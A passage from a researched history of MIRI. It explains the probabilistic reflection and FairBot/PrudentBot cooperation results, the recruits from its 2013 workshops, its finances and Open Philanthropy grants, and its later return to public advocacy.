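In other words, P would assign probability 1 to a statement that one of its own values lies between a and b if and only if that statement is true. A probabilistic version of the liar paradox shows that this is impossible. Let G be a sentence equivalent to P('G') < 1. If P(G) is below 1, then P must assign probability 1 to the statement that P('G') < 1. G is equivalent to that statement, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) = 1, then P also assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('G') < 1, so by the condition P(G) is below 1, which is again a contradiction.

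The authors kept only the left-to-right half:

a < P(φ) < b ⇒ P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

This is the reflection condition. It is a little weaker than the first version, because P may also assign probability 1 to a slightly wrong statement about itself. A reverse condition still follows, with "at most" instead of "less than". If P assigns a probability above zero to a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

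Suppose that H is the sentence "my probability is below one half", so that H ⇔ P('H') < ½.

- If P(H) were below ½, the condition would make P certain that P('H') < ½. That is H itself, so P(H) would be 1.
- If P(H) were above ½, P would be certain that P('H') > ½. That contradicts H, so P(H) would be 0.
- So P(H) must be exactly ½.

This last case causes no contradiction because the reflection condition only covers intervals with ½ strictly inside them. P assigns probability 1 to its value for H lying between 0.499 and 0.501, and does the same for any narrower interval around ½. But it assigns probability ½ to the value lying just below ½, which is correct because that possibility is H. An agent that knew its probability was exactly ½ would see that H was false and lower the probability to 0, and the paradox would return.

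### Why such probabilities exist

The example of H also illustrates the idea behind the existence proof. Suppose someone tells the agent what probability it will assign to H, and the agent then works out what probability it should assign. If the announced probability is below ½, H is true and the agent should assign it 1. If the announced probability is above ½, H is false and the agent should assign it 0. If the announced probability is ½, the agent learns only that the value is arbitrarily close to ½. The value may or may not be slightly below ½, so the agent can assign H any probability from 0 to 1, including ½. So ½ is the only announced probability that the agent can then assign to H.

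The general proof does the same for all the sentences at once.

1. Take the set A of all coherent probability functions on the enlarged language that are certain of the chosen axioms, for example those of ordinary mathematics. One can picture each function as a point in a space with one dimension for every sentence.
2. For each function P in A, list every true statement of the form "P('φ') lies between a and b". Let f(P) be the set of functions in A that are certain of everything on the list. This set is never empty, because one can always take a model of the axioms and let the new symbol stand for P.
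3. The set A has no holes or missing edges, and a mixture of any two functions in it is also in it. The same goes for each f(P).
4. If a series of functions P₁, P₂ and so on approaches P, and functions chosen from f(P₁), f(P₂) and so on approach Q, then Q is in f(P). This works because the inequalities are strict. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the same must be true of all the later functions in the series.
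5. A theorem of the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that under these conditions some P lies in its own set f(P). This P is certain of every true statement on its own list, so it satisfies the reflection condition.

### Limits of the result

The proof shows that a suitable P exists but gives no method for finding it. No computer program could calculate P exactly, because it would have to give high probabilities to everything Peano arithmetic proves and low ones to everything Peano arithmetic disproves, and logicians have shown that no program can do this.

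P also cannot assign probability 1 to the general statement that every instance of the reflection condition holds. It assigns probability 1 to each instance, but *Walkthrough* notes that doing the same for the general statement would lead to a contradiction. Christiano added in discussion that P gives the general statement probability 0. An AI that used P would therefore reason correctly about each of its probabilities but reject the principle that explains why.

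Armstrong found that under the weaker condition, P(G) has to be 1 for the sentence G, which is equivalent to P('G') < 1. G is therefore false, yet P is certain that G is true. Christiano replied that P can be mistaken about itself by an infinitely small amount, and he compared this to how programmers never test whether two decimal numbers are exactly equal. He also agreed with another reader that the enlarged theory holds only in nonstandard models, the same defect that the endless series of proof systems had.

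The result also did not get an agent past the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty of trusting a successor that reasons by the same proofs. In March 2013 Yudkowsky said that this would take a version of the result that a computer could use, and a worked example of an agent using that version to modify itself. Fallenstein observed that even simple choices were a problem, because if an agent is certain that it will not take an action, the condition does not limit what it believes would happen if it did. The agent could wrongly believe that a better action would turn out badly, and never discover the mistake.

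In *Inductive Coherence* (2016), Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues later pointed out that coherent probabilities must give probability 1 to the output of any computation that finishes, because the axioms prove what that output is. Coherent probabilities therefore cannot represent uncertainty about a calculation that has not yet been done, which is what researchers at the workshops on logical omniscience wanted to describe. They proposed using approximations to coherent probabilities instead. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) deals with probability functions that get all of arithmetic right and are uncertain only about other facts. Tarski's theorem still rules out defining any such function in the language of arithmetic.

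The reflection condition has been more useful as a source of ideas, and it helped inspire work on reflective oracles. These are imaginary devices that let an ideal agent reason about a world containing other agents as powerful as itself. A reflective oracle avoids paradox by answering at random when a definite answer would contradict itself, much as P gives H a probability of one half.

### How mathematicians received the draft

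John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside, wrote about the draft on Google+, where 26 people shared his post, and then wrote a longer article on his blog. MIRI cited an early comment by Timothy Gowers in its strategy that April, but did not report what he thought of the draft. We can therefore tell that the result caught his attention, but not whether it convinced him.

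Another reader found a mistake in the main theorem. As printed, the theorem applied only to sentences without the new symbol, which would have made it trivial. Fallenstein replied that the proof established the stronger claim and that the statement was missing a single mark. The authors corrected the error. Commenters on *Walkthrough* later noticed that the draft's coherence conditions did not quite guarantee equal probabilities for logically equivalent sentences. Changing the order of two terms fixed this.

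Another reader regretted that the reflection condition ran in only one direction. Yudkowsky said they had tried a version with "at most" in place of "less than" but had not yet succeeded. A skeptic objected that an AI would never need mathematics as strong as the standard axioms of set theory, and so would not need to trust it. Someone else answered that the problem and the result were the same for Peano arithmetic, which is far weaker.

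Opinion about the institute also improved. One commenter, who had never expected it to produce anything of scientific note, was impressed by the mathematics but saw no obvious connection to AI safety. Another still thought the institute was unlikely to succeed in its mission, but rated its chances higher than a few days before.

The attention lasted through the year. Christiano lectured on the result at Harvard on 15 October (MIRI, *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth*, 2013). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told his readers about that lecture and a talk by Yudkowsky the same month, and a comment under Aaronson's *Three things that I should've gotten around to years ago* (2013) directed people to the drafts behind the talks. Baez came to the December workshop and wrote two posts about it, so in his case the draft had the effect Muehlhauser had hoped mathematics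 would have.

### Cooperation between programs

The other main result came from the April workshop. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) asked how a program should play a single round of the game against an opponent whose code it can read. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls this subject open-source game theory.

J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee had each come up with a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself before Tennenholtz did. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects against a program that behaves identically and differs by one character. Giving it a list of other acceptable programs would help only with programs somebody had thought of beforehand. A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict its move, but if the opponent does the same,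 neither simulation ever ends.

They proposed a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When two FairBots meet, each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that they might both cooperate or both defect. Löb's theorem settles which, because a system that can prove □X → X ("if X is provable, then X is true") can also prove X. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

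1. The second program cooperates if there is a proof of A, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" also gives a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".
4. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

Before the workshop, Vladimir Slepnev had proved in an unpublished draft that FairBot cooperates with itself. Barasz and colleagues used two separate programs in the step shown here to make clear that the programs need not be copies. They can be written in different programming languages, or even search for proofs in logical systems that contradict each other, provided the systems share enough logic to support the argument.

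The programs cooperate because cooperating is the action that needs a proof. A rule of cooperating unless you can prove that the other program will defect sounds more trusting, but two programs that follow it will both defect, because Löb's theorem guarantees that each will find such a proof.

### A more careful program

FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everybody, when it could defect at no risk and score more. Barasz and colleagues offered an example for readers who might think this decent of FairBot. A person with a cold would normally stay at home to protect other people. The virus could have mutated into something much worse but did not, so the person is formally in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that cooperated, yet nobody would feel obliged to go out and infect their friends in return.

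They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot does not meet the second condition. This table shows the move each program on the left makes against each program along the top.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
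| CooperateBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| DefectBot | defects | defects | defects | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger logic for its second test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that no such proof exists, because it would prove everything if it were inconsistent, and by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove its own consistency. So PrudentBot uses Peano arithmetic with an extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that axiom, PrudentBot could not cooperate with itself.

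Barasz and colleagues proved that if a program of this type considers only how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Once there is a proof that FairBot will cooperate, such a program cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. To provably cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot, a program must therefore check how its opponent treats a third program. Two of the researchers also wrote a program that works out how any two programs of this type will play, and used it to check the results.

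### Limits of robust cooperation

PrudentBot is not the best possible program, and "best" is hard to define. For any two programs of this type that ever behave differently, a third exists that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs it can prove will cooperate with DefectBot, so it rewards foolishness. Other programs cooperate only after a long chain of reasoning, and any program of this type that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with the slowest of them. The authors thought that TrollBot was unlikely to arise naturally and that PrudentBot was good enough for the opponents it was likely to meet, but they could not make that reasoning precise.

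They also acknowledged how far their results were from real situations. They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Their programs exchange source code perfectly and may need impossibly long computations. They did not think the results carried over easily to people, who can't read one another nearly so well, or to governments or companies. They claimed to have shown only that a better approach to such decisions is possible.

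Some problems remain even when programs can read each other's code perfectly. Many games have several fair outcomes, and programs like FairBot offer no way to choose between them. Three programs that must divide a prize by majority vote face a harder problem, since any two can agree to leave out the third.

Researchers have since dealt with one of the objections, that FairBot as first described may search forever, by limiting the search to proofs up to some fixed length. Barasz and colleagues relied on logicians' existing versions of Löb's theorem for short proofs. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019) proves a version for systems with limited computing resources, such as the software that engineers use to verify other software, and shows that programs using it can still cooperate safely. According to the survey *Math for AI safety*, two copies of the limited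 FairBot cooperate once the permitted length is large enough. The survey also describes a recent project that states the theory in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and automatically writes the proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs. It still calls FairBot "a proof of concept".

### Recruits from the workshops

The institute hired several employees through the workshops, though slowly. Christiano was already a research associate when he came to the first one. Herreshoff and Barasz became associates within a month of it but kept their jobs at Google, where Herreshoff still worked in 2016.

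Of the eight people who joined the April 2013 workshop, Fallenstein and Daniel Dewey of Oxford were already associates of the institute. At least three of the eight later worked for it: Fallenstein, Critch, who had come as a guest from the University of California, Berkeley, and Patrick LaVictoire, a guest from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists all three as its own people by November 2016. Nate Soares, who wrote up one of the December results, had also joined the staff by then.

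The institute can't credit all of this to the workshops. Critch was a founder of CFAR and had known the institute's staff for at least a year, and Fallenstein had been writing about its research problems on Less Wrong. LaVictoire's work is more clearly connected to the workshops. He announced the cooperation paper on Less Wrong as one of three projects from the April workshop, and he helped develop its ideas further. In September, workshop participants built on his framework.

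Jacob Steinhardt also attended the April workshop, but he still argued against methods based on logic at the meeting that October. He knew the institute's mathematics at first hand, which makes him a better-informed critic than most.

By spring 2014, the workshops were attracting mostly past participants. MIRI planned the seventh, on decision theory and tiling agents, for 3–11 May, and everyone on the participant list had attended an earlier one.

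## What followed: money, hiring, papers and the return to public advocacy

Without a conference or rationality courses to pay for, the institute built up a reserve in 2013. Its net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) grew from about $752,000 to $1.78 million.

### Income and spending, 2010 to 2014

The amounts below are in thousands of dollars and come from tax data published by ProPublica. "Ordinary income" excludes asset sales and two cryptocurrency gifts, worth about $525,000 in 2013 and $105,000 in 2014.

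| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 915 | 946 | 1,634 | 1,722 | 1,128 |
| Donations | 756 | 664 | 1,006 | 1,329 | 1,238 |
| Summit and other program income | 159 | 282 | 295 | 1 | 7 |
| Sales of assets | 0 | 0 | 332 | 366 | −129 |
| Ordinary income | 915 | 946 | 1,302 | 832 | 1,152 |
| Spending | 645 | 956 | 1,314 | 702 | 948 |
| Salaries | 201 | 321 | 428 | 301 | 438 |
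| Net assets at year end | 440 | 430 | 752 | 1,778 | 2,186 |
| Staff (people) | – | 7 | – | 5 | 8 |

The staff numbers are only roughly comparable. The five for 2013 were working full-time at the end of the year, while the eight for 2014 include anyone the institute employed during the year.

One-off sums made up a little over half of the institute's income in 2013. Excluding them, income fell by more than a third, to less than the institute had received in 2010. Spending fell even faster, so the institute would still have covered its 2013 costs with about $130,000 to spare. In 2012, without the money from the Summit, it would have run a small deficit. The restructuring therefore gave the institute a budget it could afford, while most of its new reserve came from the sale and from one donor.

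That donor was Jed McCaleb, who had not given before. He gave the $525,000 in XRP, a cryptocurrency, and by late March 2014 the institute had sold about a quarter of it for $227,000. Later sales probably went less well. The institute's 2014 tax return shows a loss of $129,000 on sales of assets, although its other investments gained about $97,000.

The 2014 return is also hard to compare with earlier ones because the institute switched that year from recording money when it arrived to recording it when it was owed. According to the copy of the return on Civic Intelligence, the change required an adjustment of about $664,000, spread over four years. This may explain why the returns show donations other than McCaleb's growing by about 40 percent in 2014, while the institute's own donor records show only slight growth. The same return lists $14,316 as a "recovered loss from settlement", which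 was probably money from the 2009 theft.

### Who gave, and why

MIRI reported that it raised about 75 percent more in the twelve months from March 2013 than in the previous twelve. Without McCaleb's gift, the growth was under 20 percent. Muehlhauser warned that a fair comparison was difficult because some supporters had bought Summit tickets instead of donating, the earlier accounts included CFAR's donors, and some people who had given to support rationality training now gave to CFAR.

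The institute still relied on a few rich donors, as the outside reviewer of its tax returns had noticed in 2011. McCaleb, Thiel and Tallinn gave more than half of the money it raised in those twelve months. The institute had begun applying for grants late in 2013 but had received none.

MIRI's fundraising appeals became more successful. The winter 2012 appeal had overrun its deadline. The next winter, Thiel matched donations, offering three dollars for every dollar from people who gave $5,000 or more for the first time, and MIRI announced that the appeal had finished three weeks early. The summer 2014 appeal raised about $400,000, half of it from matching donors. Soares (2015) reported that the next summer's appeal had raised $631,957 from 263 donors, more than any before it.

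Muehlhauser also asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first found the institute. Of about 35 who answered, 21 had found it through Yudkowsky's posts on Less Wrong or on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he wrote before Less Wrong, and four through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Nearly all gave because they thought the mission highly important, and about half also mentioned excitement about the technical research.

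The new program thus appealed mostly to donors whom the old outreach had already found. The institute had great difficulty attracting anyone who had not spent time around effective altruism, rationality or the subject of existential risk. It did gain many new donors in 2014, mainly through small gifts during SV Gives, a one-day appeal for charities in Silicon Valley. The appeal raised about $175,000 for the institute, including about $63,000 in prizes and matching money from people who would not normally have supported it.

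### Muehlhauser's review of 2013

Muehlhauser published a five-part review of the year between December 2013 and April 2014, covering operations, outreach, strategic and expository research, Friendly AI research, and fundraising. He called the review personal and qualitative because the institute had not yet found numbers that tracked what it cared about.

Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had made little progress on measurement or experiments. This was a failure by his own standards, because the quick experiments he had planned in April 2013 depended on measuring results. He said he had spent too much time improving the office, and had even run the logistics of some workshops himself to make sure they went well. He also admitted that he had set no deadlines for working out how to measure progress, because the task felt too abstract.

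In mid-2012, Muehlhauser recalled, he would start a task and find that it required four documents nobody had written. The institute's administration improved. It moved to a larger office near the Berkeley campus, automated much of its record-keeping and won an exemption from the annual limit on visas for skilled foreign workers. More than 450 people signed up for a website that organized volunteers, but together they did only about 25 hours of work a month.

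Muehlhauser revealed that the institute had provisionally decided to cut back its outreach when it began negotiating the sale of the Summit in mid-2012. It would have kept running the conference if the sale had fallen through. His argument in April 2013 that Oxford and Cambridge could do outreach better therefore supported a decision that had at first depended on finding a buyer.

He found little evidence that the remaining direct outreach worked. The new website drew about 28,600 visitors a month, nearly twice as many as the old one. But the only general talks he knew had led to donations were those he gave at the Effective Altruism Summit. Networking events where the staff talked about the dangers of AI had "produced negligible value", and two events for supporters in 2013 led to no major press stories.

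Muehlhauser was much more positive about outreach that taught people to reason or to think about doing good, and that mentioned AI later or not at all. The institute had sent more than 2,500 paperback copies of the first 17 chapters of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel to schools, universities and companies. Chapter 17 of the online version got unusually many visits. The paperback stopped there, so Muehlhauser guessed that 100 to 400 people a month finished it and continued online. He planned to give Yudkowsky more time to write the novel.

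### What the institute wrote in 2013

The institute had promised to put mathematics first, but it published a good deal on other subjects in 2013. MIRI counted twelve strategic or expository papers and book chapters, 23 analytical blog posts and 16 interviews with experts. It later counted ten technical papers and reports from the same year, seven of which were unusually short notes from the December workshop.

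Some of this was due to timing. The four book chapters dated from 2011 and 2012, but their publisher did not release them until 2013. The institute had also been writing more before it turned to mathematics. MIRI told supporters in January 2013 that it had produced more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined, although some had not yet been published.

Muehlhauser thought the strategic work had largely done what he wanted but had taught the institute little. He wrote that it might take ten doctoral theses' worth of work to find evidence that doubled the odds of one answer to an important strategic question. He also concluded that writing up existing ideas was usually more valuable per hour than new strategic research, because he and his colleagues at Oxford had a large backlog of analysis that nobody had explained clearly. Wei Dai had told him something similar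 on Less Wrong.

Interviews were the quickest way for staff to learn from experts. Each took a few hours of staff time, whereas a long analytical post took between 10 and 60. Muehlhauser planned to publish at least four interviews a month in 2014 and published 54 that year, but by mid-year he had decided that they were bringing diminishing returns.

He judged that the institute had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as it had from 2000 to 2012. The earlier work consisted only of a few non-technical works, some writing on decision theory and three "somewhat technical" papers by two other researchers. He also thought that Yudkowsky alone had made far more unpublished progress before 2013 than the institute and its workshops made that year. So the new strategy clearly increased the amount of published research, but the evidence that it sped up the research itself is much weaker.

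The workshops had drawn 35 researchers in 2013, and MIRI had received 227 serious applications to attend future ones. Almost all of the 35 were under 30. Fifteen had doctorates, but only three held university posts as assistant professors or higher. Muehlhauser wanted more experienced people, who would know the existing literature and how to write for journals. The researchers he most wanted to recruit often complained that the institute's work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand.

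He was also disappointed that the newcomers had done little independent work on Friendly AI afterwards. By the end of the year he believed that people who approached the problems only as mathematics could work all day on closely related questions and produce nothing useful, and that the researchers who had contributed by far the most were thinking explicitly about Friendly AI. This weakens his argument that mathematics could attract people who did not share the institute's assumptions, since the institute still had to persuade them about AI before they became much help.

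Only one of the five full-time employees at the end of 2013, Yudkowsky, was a researcher, and he spent part of the year on the novel. Muehlhauser defended the ratio, saying that good administrators were easier to find than good researchers and that every hour of a researcher's time was valuable. In 2014 the institute still spent more on management (about $481,000) than on its programs (about $419,000), partly because it paid $108,000 in legal fees.

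### New researchers and a new director

In March 2014 MIRI announced that it had hired two researchers whom it had met or tested at the workshops (MIRI 2014). Benja Fallenstein had attended four of them. Nate Soares, a programmer at Google, had worked through much of a reading list that the institute had put on its website a year earlier, which prepared him for the December workshop. Robby Bensinger joined part-time to write explanations of the open problems. Katja Grace, who had written a report for the institute on how fast algorithms improve, also joined.

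The institute found Fallenstein and Soares in large part through the workshops and the reading list, but McCaleb's gift allowed it to hire them so soon. Muehlhauser wrote that the gift had let the research program advance faster than he had planned. Patrick LaVictoire, another workshop participant, joined in March 2015, bringing the number of full-time technical researchers to four.

The institute held only one workshop in 2014, to give its researchers time to write. It released 14 technical papers and reports, including an overview of its research agenda. It also began to support MIRIx groups, which met locally to study the agenda. By early 2015 there were 14 groups around the world, and about 85 people had attended at least one meeting. MIRI (2015) nevertheless judged that the research program had grown less than planned, mainly because it had too few staff to recruit people. The institute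 had hoped to raise $1.7 million in 2014 but raised $1.24 million, having decided to concentrate on recruiting.

Meanwhile, public interest in the dangers of AI grew greatly, which the institute credited mostly to others. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk spoke to the press about the subject, and both the Cambridge centre and the new Future of Life Institute did substantial outreach. These efforts support the claim that others could do outreach better, though the institute had spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of Bostrom's book. In its plan for the rest of 2014, MIRI said that events had made it more confident in its direction and that it would cut its own outreach further.

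Muehlhauser stepped down in 2015, and Soares took over as executive director at the beginning of June, as he wrote in *I am Nate Soares, AMA*. According to *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares*, he had written about a dozen papers in little over a year, half of them as primary author and six for the research agenda. He had gone from his first workshop to running the institute in about eighteen months. Muehlhauser had risen as quickly, but Soares was a researcher who had joined through the new strategy.

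### What Open Philanthropy thought of the mathematics

Open Philanthropy made the most thorough outside assessment in 2016. It arranged reviews of five papers that the institute considered among its best from 2015 and 2016. All five were on "agent foundations", the institute's name by then for the kind of research it had begun in 2013. Open Philanthropy then gave the institute $500,000 for a year. MIRI (2016) called this its largest grant so far and hoped to use it, with other gifts, to double its research team.

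Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) that it made the grant despite "strong reservations" and had found the work especially difficult to evaluate. Its technical advisors thought the agenda had limited potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI, compared with other research. They agreed that it was unlikely to be useful if, within 20 years, people used deep learning (training large neural networks on data) to build transformative AI, meaning roughly AI with effects as large as those of the industrial revolution.

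Steinhardt had made a similar objection in October 2013, and the success of deep learning since then supports both objections. The theorems may still be useful, since some of the questions about trust do not depend on how an AI works. But the institute had hoped outsiders would find mathematics easier to judge than forecasts, and a well-funded outsider still found the quality of the work hard to assess despite great effort.

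Open Philanthropy gave the money anyway, partly because the institute might improve, had been very early to describe the problem of giving machines the right values, and increased the supply of researchers. Yudkowsky had done that early work long before 2013. The workshops helped increase the supply of researchers, but so did Less Wrong and the other movement-building that the institute had cut back.

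Open Philanthropy gave more in later years but kept its doubts. In 2017 it granted $3.75 million over three years, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) repeated its earlier reservations about the agenda. In 2019 it granted about $2.65 million over two years, though its view of the basic arguments on each side had changed little. In 2020 it gave $7.7 million over two years, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

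In 2018 the institute decided to keep most new research private by default, in case it helped people build dangerous systems, a risk Dai had raised five years earlier. The policy addressed that risk, but donors and other researchers could check much less of the work. Being able to check results had been one of the expected advantages of mathematical research.

### The return to public advocacy

The institute's income reached $25.6 million in 2021, mostly from gifts of cryptocurrency, including one from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The institute had more money than ever when it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022 and scaled back its plans for alignment research (the newer name for work on giving AI systems the right goals), so the change that followed had little to do with money.

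The institute gave its reasons in its January 2024 strategy update. It now thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent a disaster. It also believed that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had made the public and policymakers far more willing to discuss the possibility of AI killing everyone, and that governments might act. It aimed for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It planned to explain the danger to a broad audience and to continue some research at a lower priority than before.

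This reversed the institute's 2013 choice to leave the public argument to others. But the new advocacy differs from the outreach of the Summit years, which aimed to attract donors and researchers who might help build a Friendly AI. The institute now wants governments to stop everyone from building a superhuman AI until people know how to do so safely. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its tax return for 2024, still opens with the mission it adopted in 2013.

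Some of the people behind the change had joined during the years of reform. In 2023 Malo Bourgon became chief executive, Soares became president and Alex Vermeer became chief operating officer. Bourgon had gone full-time at the end of 2012 and spent 2013 improving the office, where Vermeer joined him that year.

By the end of 2024 MIRI had a technical governance team, which studies how governments might control AI development, and was hiring more communications staff. MIRI (2024) also mentioned a forthcoming book, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That title is much less cautious than the name the institute chose in 2013.

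The institute has paid for this work largely from its reserves. It had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, and in 2024 it received only $596,000 in donations, less than the Singularity Institute had raised in 2011. It spent $6.5 million that year, about two-thirds of it on salaries. Its net assets had fallen from $29.6 million at the end of 2021 to $15.2 million, enough for about three more years at the same rate of loss.

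The institute still does research. A copy of its staff page on Longterm Wiki, from March 2026 or later, lists communications staff, technical governance researchers and a few people whose title is simply "Research". One of them is Fallenstein, who came to the 2013 workshops and now uses the first name Benya.
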